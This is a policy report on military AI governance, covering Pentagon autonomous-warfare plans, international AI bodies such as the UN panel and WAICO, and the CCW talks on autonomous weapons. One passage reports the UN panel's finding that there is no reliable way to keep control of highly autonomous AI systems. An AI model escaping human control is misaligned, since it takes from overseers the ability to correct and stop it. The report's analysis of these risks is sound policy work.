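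Pentagon oversight has not kept up. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

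The Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The 240-fold increase is partly due to accounting. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that the request combines spending on all unmanned systems, including training and maintenance.

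The Pentagon may not get most of this money. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bulk of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that this route appeared blocked by early December. Funding also doesn't guarantee results. An earlier programme, Replicator, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but DroneXL (2026) cites a Washington Times review that put the number in the hundreds.

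On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

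The command is still only a plan. Trump can create it without Congress, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would authorise something similar with narrower purchasing powers, but the House has not agreed to it. A day after Hegseth's speech, the Army ordered the creation of its own command for autonomous systems. It wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and mine-clearing equipment by fiscal 2028, as Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports. "Autonomous" is a broad term here, and includes vehicles that can drive themselves through a minefield but need not select human targets.

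### The American rule on human judgment

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued with small changes in 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a person does not have to approve each attack. A system that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, may leave no time for approval.

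Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the directive, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive also doesn't cover early research. It mainly requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before full development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. This makes it a weak tool for redirecting military research, because it applies only after most of the research is over.

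In June 2026 Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could bring a major change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for a more limited revision, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

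According to NDTV, the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision of its guidance on choosing targets in April. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a human initiates the action. A person who only monitors a fast system may have just seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. The revision warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. It describes possible future systems, so it does not necessarily contradict the Pentagon's statement that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

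### How each side's programme justifies the other's

American documents often cite foreign programmes as a reason to hurry. Trump's June memorandum says competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." The targeting guidance says adversaries' advances may require American forces to adopt completely autonomous systems. China's 2019 defence white paper made a similar argument, accusing the United States of intensifying competition between major countries and warning that China's military faced "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap.

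Each government may be overestimating the other. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of these writers thought the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI, though they also saw AI as a chance to catch up. However, researchers who want funding have a reason to say their country is behind, and the articles predate DeepSeek's best-known models.

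American announcements could mislead Chinese planners just as easily. If they took the 2026 budget request at face value, they would see the 240-fold increase but might miss the bookkeeping behind it and its trouble in Congress. The thousands of drones planned under Replicator also looked more threatening than the hundreds that arrived.

Some of the people making these forecasts would profit from a bigger programme. Hegseth has asked Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former politician Newt Gingrich to lead a study of future warfare, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons. They may know the technology better than most generals, but they are unlikely to recommend buying less of it. Similarly, in the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles,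 but satellite photographs later showed that the United States had more.

If fear of American programmes partly drives Chinese military research, an American slowdown could reduce that research, and leakage would be negative instead of zero, as the formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* implies. But the PLA also wants AI for a possible war over Taiwan, where American tanks, ships and aircraft would worry it even if they contained no AI. The procurement records list what the PLA wants to buy but seldom give reasons, so they are not enough to distinguish these motives.

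## Which international bodies deal with AI, and what powers do they have?

Several international bodies now deal with AI, but none can inspect a country's laboratories, order it to stop a line of research or punish it for breaking a promise. They mostly publish evidence, hold meetings and write voluntary principles. The table compares them with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, which has inspectors.

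| Body | Members | Legal basis | Money and staff | Powers over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | UN resolution, 2025 | Existing UN staff, donations | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Same resolution | Existing UN staff, donations | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories | Treaty signed in July 2026 | Members' fees, donations, paid projects | Council takes decisions; no known inspections or sanctions |
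| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Political declarations | Host's own | None |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Joint statement | Members' own | None |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies | Political declarations | No permanent staff | None |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Treaty of 1960 | Permanent secretariat | AI principles are voluntary |
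| IAEA | About 180 countries | Treaty in force since 1957 | About 2,500 staff, over €400 million a year | Inspects; can report breaches to the UN Security Council |

The main attempts at binding rules are the EU's AI Act and a treaty on AI and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe.

### The UN's scientists

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of scientists on AI and an annual meeting of governments. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to the "non-military domain". Negotiators spelled out this limit only in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. States discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes many of the 2025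 talks on AI and international security as still exploratory.

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and China and the United States have two each. Some members work for companies that sell AI. Silvio Savarese, for example, is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. Members must disclose such conflicts of interest.

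The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its records. But when it appointed the members in February 2026, by 117 votes to two, the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to rely on existing UN resources and donations. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and other help, and names 21 people in its secretariat, several from other UN agencies. It published the report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting.

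The Panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems, and warned that AI allows governments and companies to monitor whole populations person by person. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence of how well they work in practice. Governments that want to redirect research therefore have little to guide their choice of policy.

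If two countries have 90% of this computing power, an agreement between them could cover most frontier model training, though it would do much less about facial recognition.

The Panel does not recommend policies, because the resolution requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also thought that recommendations would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

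SpaceDaily compares the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the UN. The climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate treaty two years later. A similar treaty to regulate AI looks unlikely for now. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees no discussion of one at the UN.

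### The Global Dialogue

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Most governments seem to want more AI. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to prioritise capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack computers, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first.

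The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the meeting. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they saw:

- AI could do a great deal of good if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills, and those with little of it need investment and help.
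- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work on it together.

These points include no limits on what anyone may build or use, no mention of surveillance, no proposal for a treaty or a regulator, and no request that countries report what their laboratories are doing. They are the co-chairs' own observations, not a text that governments negotiated.

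Panellists in the session on human rights called for concrete obligations and "red lines", according to *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening, although the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss them.

The Dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas", which would be the first text that governments themselves agree through the Dialogue. The General Assembly can decide at its session starting in September 2027 whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

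### China's new organisation

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight states that signed later, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

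The members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC's list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU country.

The treaty is mainly about spreading AI. According to Magliveras's article-by-article account, WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help them build skills, align technical standards and encourage open-source software. Members pay an annual contribution and can leave on a year's notice. The account describes no obligation for members to restrict research or open their laboratories to inspectors.

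The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI. This excludes armies but not necessarily police forces, so an interior ministry could perhaps find a facial recognition supplier through WAICO.

WAICO's Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could pass a decision. It is unclear whether such a decision would bind members that voted against it. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce legally binding principles, but it has produced none so far.

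The treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the Russian government accepted it under a decree that took effect on 26 November. It is unclear whether a third country has followed. Delegates have already met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit. An Iranian diplomat there urged action against military AI, which the treaty does not cover.

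### Development aid or Chinese influence?

Chinese officials present WAICO as help for poorer countries. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, calls it a response to demands from the Global South to close the digital divide. According to Caixin Global, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. These countries need help, since the UN Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, let alone build them.

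Others see WAICO as a way for China to set the rules. China proposed it, hosts it and has far better AI than most of the other members. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will adopt Chinese standards. In 2019 the Financial Times had already reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing international standards for facial recognition at the ITU, whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy.

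Experts at a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were less impressed, seeing WAICO as mostly an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. They also said few African countries had signed. That criticism seems unfair, because ten of the 29 original signatories were African.

Both readings can be right. A ministry whose staff learn on Chinese models gains useful skills and is probably more likely to buy Chinese systems later. This matters most for surveillance systems, which China already sells disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, as Beraja and colleagues found. But China has only one vote in WAICO, and it is too early to tell which standards the organisation will promote.

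### Summits, testing institutes and rich countries' clubs

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain also commissioned a scientific review of those risks, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and which first appeared in full in January 2025. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they would set themselves. This is probably the most specific promise to come out of the summits, but it is voluntary and each company judges its own compliance.

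Later summits focused less on safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. At the latest summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, both the United States and China supported the declaration, but it contained no binding commitments. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

National AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, but not China. Members compare methods for testing models and have tested AI agents together.

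These institutes probably have more direct experience of frontier models than any UN body, but they usually need a company's permission to test a model before its release. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. Companies can report how they follow it to the OECD, an economic organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that the G7 process updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' declarations at the June summit in Évian did not mention it. The leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies.

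The OECD can take decisions that bind its members, but it chose to issue its 2019 AI principles as a non-binding recommendation. The principles still spread well beyond its membership, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed a version of them within weeks. This is encouraging for those who want a small group of countries to act first, although China could easily endorse the principles because they did not require it to change anything.

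The UN Panel calls all these groups and meetings "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests a permanent forum at the UN. The description is fair, though a UN panel may be inclined to favour the UN.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration does not want a global AI regulator. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit adds that he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but describes no mechanism for this.

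The United States works with other governments on AI when the aim is growth or security of supply. It leads Pax Silica, a group that tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June summit. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Within the United States, Trump has asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release, but has ruled out making this compulsory.

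The American position has reasonable arguments behind it. Nearly 200 governments would take years to negotiate rules, while the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to a study cited by the UN Panel. Governments that spy on their own citizens would also help write the rules. But the existing bodies have no power to stifle anything, so for now Trump is objecting to powers they might gain later.

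China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. It presents WAICO as support for the UN, although Caixin Global notes that WAICO is outside the UN system. China's 2023 proposal combined this UN role with respect for national sovereignty, which in practice means each government decides how to use AI on its own people. A UN process on these terms would be unlikely to restrict police surveillance in China or anywhere else.

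China also gives up little by supporting the UN, because developing countries have a majority there and many of them welcome Chinese technology. It is not among the Panel's listed donors, though it pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget.

China has invited its rivals to join WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The European Commission has also received an invitation, the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az reports, but the EU had already joined Pax Silica. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO treaty in July, so the two groups are not completely separate.

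In an analysis summarised by PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute strongly criticises American policy but thinks the two countries could cooperate on the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons and of AI that helps people make biological weapons. The UN Panel, the Dialogue and WAICO would need new mandates to take up autonomous weapons, because all three exclude military AI.

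### What the nuclear agency has

The IAEA can inspect countries because, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Inspectors check compliance by measuring uranium and plutonium, installing cameras and seals, and comparing what they find with what the state has declared. If a state breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as it did on Iran in 2006.

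Governments have not agreed worldwide which kinds of AI research to give up, so inspectors would have no rule to enforce even if laboratories let them in. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and states without nuclear weapons accept inspections as part of the deal. WAICO offers technology without asking for restraint in return.

A weak international body can gain powers over time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, largely to promote peaceful nuclear technology, and its inspections expanded greatly only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. WAICO or a UN body could develop in the same way if governments first agreed on what to inspect.

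An exact copy of the IAEA might not restrain the United States and China, which have most of the computing power for frontier AI. They are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and these states accept inspections of civilian sites only voluntarily. The United States and China also each have a veto in the Security Council, so either could block any sanctions against itself.

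## What rules on military AI have states agreed?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The general law of war applies to it, and governments have added UN resolutions and voluntary principles. In September 2026 they agreed on what an international instrument on autonomous weapons might contain, but they have not decided whether it should be binding.

### What the law of war already requires

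Armies that use AI have to follow international humanitarian law, which limits how they may fight. The rule of distinction allows them to attack fighters and military objects but never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage it offers. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check a target, and to call off the attack if they find the target is not a military one.

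These rules are hard for a machine to apply because they depend so much on the situation. A camera may recognise a rifle, but the person holding it could be a soldier, a farmer or a fighter trying to surrender, whom the law protects. The Turkish broadcaster Anews points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. That makes it difficult to take precautions for nearby civilians.

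The rules also apply when AI only suggests targets. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is accurate, their 20-second checks are hard to reconcile with the duty of precaution.

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Of the binding rules, this one comes closest to covering research, because it applies while a weapon is still in development. But each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result, and only a minority are known to have a regular review procedure. About 175 states have joined the 1977 treaty. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

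Software makes these reviews less reliable. A lawyer's opinion on an artillery shell can stay valid for decades, but a software update can quickly change what a drone recognises as a tank. States have not agreed when a modified weapon needs a new review.

### The dispute over whether this is enough

Russia thinks existing law is sufficient. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026. The delegate accepted that humans must control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. The United States asked for more work on how the existing rules apply, and for states to voluntarily share how they follow them.

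Supporters of this view can argue that autonomous weapons might protect civilians, because a machine does not panic and can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. This is plausible for an anti-ship missile at sea, where there are few civilians and warships look distinctive, but much less plausible for a weapon used in a city.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a treaty with additional rules. In a working paper, ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting others to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A house can also be a lawful target if fighters are using it, but a weapon can't detect that from its shape.

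The strongest reason for new rules is that the existing ones don't specify how much human control is enough. One army might have an officer approve each strike, while another might switch on a weapon and leave it to patrol for a week, and both could claim to be following the law. Austria warned at the September meeting against "a myriad of national approaches". It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible. If a weapon kills civilians because of an error that nobody foresaw, a court may be unable to convict the commander, because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness.

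A more precise rule, though, could take governments years to write and no longer fit the technology when it is finished. It might also accidentally forbid missile defences that have to react faster than a person can.

### From the first talks to a shared text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum for talks on autonomous weapons, is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

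The talks began in 2014. India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025). The convention's 2021 Review Conference also ended without agreement on negotiations. In a press release published by UNA-UK, campaigners blamed a minority that included the United States and Russia. Routine business could also be difficult. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes an annual meeting that lasted 31 minutes, skipped the general debate and went straight to its final report.

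In 2023 the parties all agreed on a mandate for a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025), without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026.

Defining an autonomous weapon was the hardest part. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The chair explained on the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the final version also depends on what a system can do rather than what its designers intended.

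The chair also distinguished between targets that people pick and targets that they only describe. A weapon seems to fall outside the definition if soldiers choose a particular column of tanks and it steers itself there, but inside if they tell it to look for tanks and it selects which ones to hit. On this reading, most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot marks the target, and neither is Lavender, because it only produced a list. The talks therefore leave out most of the military AI in use today.

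The experts agreed that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. They also agreed on restrictions for systems that cannot comply and measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It applies only humanitarian law, although the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had affirmed that human rights law applies too. Human rights law matters most outside war, for example if border guards used such weapons.

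The removal of references to design and development was the most important cut for anyone who wants to redirect research. The text still includes safety measures for different stages of a weapon's life, but it mainly concerns how armies use these weapons rather than what laboratories invent. India and Türkiye both insisted that the talks should not hold back legitimate research. Türkiye also put on record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

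### The November 2026 Review Conference

More states support binding rules than are ready to negotiate a treaty. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports that 130 states had expressed support for binding rules of some kind by August 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 that were ready to start negotiating, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members.

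Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, start negotiations. Campaigners wanted the negotiations to finish within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The proposal failed. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules. Ukraine, which depends on AI-guided drones more than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

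The parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The same group of experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

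The experts can now write the instrument itself and not just a list of elements. The choice of verb may matter less than the campaigners fear. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted a binding treaty five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the weapons experts must also agree on what kind of instrument to write. Russia or the United States can refuse in 2028, as they did in 2026.

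The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. A review conference is meant to review how well states follow the existing convention, but the parties never did so because they argued so much about procedure.

### How states vote at the UN

The General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, so a few countries cannot block them, but the resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

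| Year | For | Against | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | Attention to an urgent problem, and a UN report on it |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Completion of the experts' elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The number of states in favour has hardly changed, but they are now voting for something more demanding. The United States voted for the first resolution, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), but in 2026 it joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting against, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

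In December 2025 the full UN General Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The resolution did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva, but the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. A year earlier, only Russia and North Korea had voted against a similar resolution.

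A third resolution, in December 2025, demanded human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. It passed by 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that did not. The American, British and French governments had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But the resolution also covers communications, and nuclear powers rarely accept instructions from the Assembly about their arsenals.

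### China's narrow ban

China says it supports a binding agreement, but the weapons it wants to ban are ones that hardly any army would build. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It set out its definition that year and returned to it in a 2022 paper, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

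- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop in ways that people did not expect.

A weapon counts as unacceptable only if it meets all five criteria, so an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target is already illegal, because it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Commanders would also have little use for a weapon they could not stop and that might attack their own troops.

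Chinese officials have since used somewhat broader language. In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to a security conference in Singapore, opposed both the development and the use of lethal weapons without human control. Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons* reports him saying that China would support a binding instrument "when conditions are mature", but does not specify those conditions.

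China has voted just as cautiously. It abstained in votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025, and was not among the five states opposed in 2026. At the preparatory meeting in September, it asked only for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

The Chinese army's purchases are consistent with this position, mainly because the position rules out so little. The procurement records that CSET studied include drone swarms and targeting software. The 2022 paper would allow a swarm that selects and attacks its own targets if an officer could call it back. China can therefore present itself as more willing than the United States to sign a treaty, without giving up anything it is known to be buying.

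China's position has some value because China, unlike Russia, accepts in principle that some autonomous weapons need a binding ban. Other states could test how serious China is by proposing a ban that drops one or two of the five characteristics, starting with the requirement that nobody can stop the weapon.

### Voluntary principles

The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, and the main one is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee risky uses, test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also included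 a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

The declaration covers far more than the CCW talks do, including software that helps officers plan or choose targets. It doesn't prohibit any weapon, and nobody checks whether the signatories comply. Most of it resembles the Pentagon's earlier guidelines for itself, and the October 2026 report on the Pentagon's AI projects showed that the Pentagon follows its own principles unevenly.

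The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The summits have lost support as their texts have become more specific.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | "Blueprint for action" | About 60 | Yes | No |
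| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The organisers of the summit in The Hague did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The call to action issued there was vague enough for both the United States and China to accept. Under the principles from A Coruña, governments should keep humans responsible for AI-enabled weapons, set clear chains of command and, where national security allows, share information about how they oversee military AI. These requests are modest, and Trump and Xi endorsed human involvement in military decisions nine months later. But the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit what they could do against adversaries.

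That comparison fits binding limits on weapons better than it fits these principles. Testing a targeting system properly makes an army more effective as well as safer, so a government has good reason to do it even if its rivals don't. The drop from about 60 signatures to 35 probably had more to do with politics, especially the Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI, than with any military disadvantage of following the principles.

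### What could follow by 2028

A binding CCW protocol by 2028 looks unlikely. Russia would have to reverse a position it has held for years, and the United States would have to reverse its own while planning a new command for autonomous warfare. The next US president takes office in January 2029, too late to affect the outcome.

The experts are more likely to produce voluntary guidance, perhaps a longer version of the elements with advice on testing and legal reviews. This could still be useful, because armies could copy the definition into their manuals and judges could consult it when deciding what precautions a commander should have taken. But the guidance would probably leave each state to decide how much human control is enough.

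If talks deadlock, any party to the CCW can propose a new protocol under Article 8, and the UN has to call a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties agree. That takes 65 of the 128 parties. Although 70 already support negotiations, some of them might not use this route. South Africa wants a treaty but has warned against taking the talks outside the convention's framework, and France wants a mandate that everyone can accept. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could probably block the result there too.

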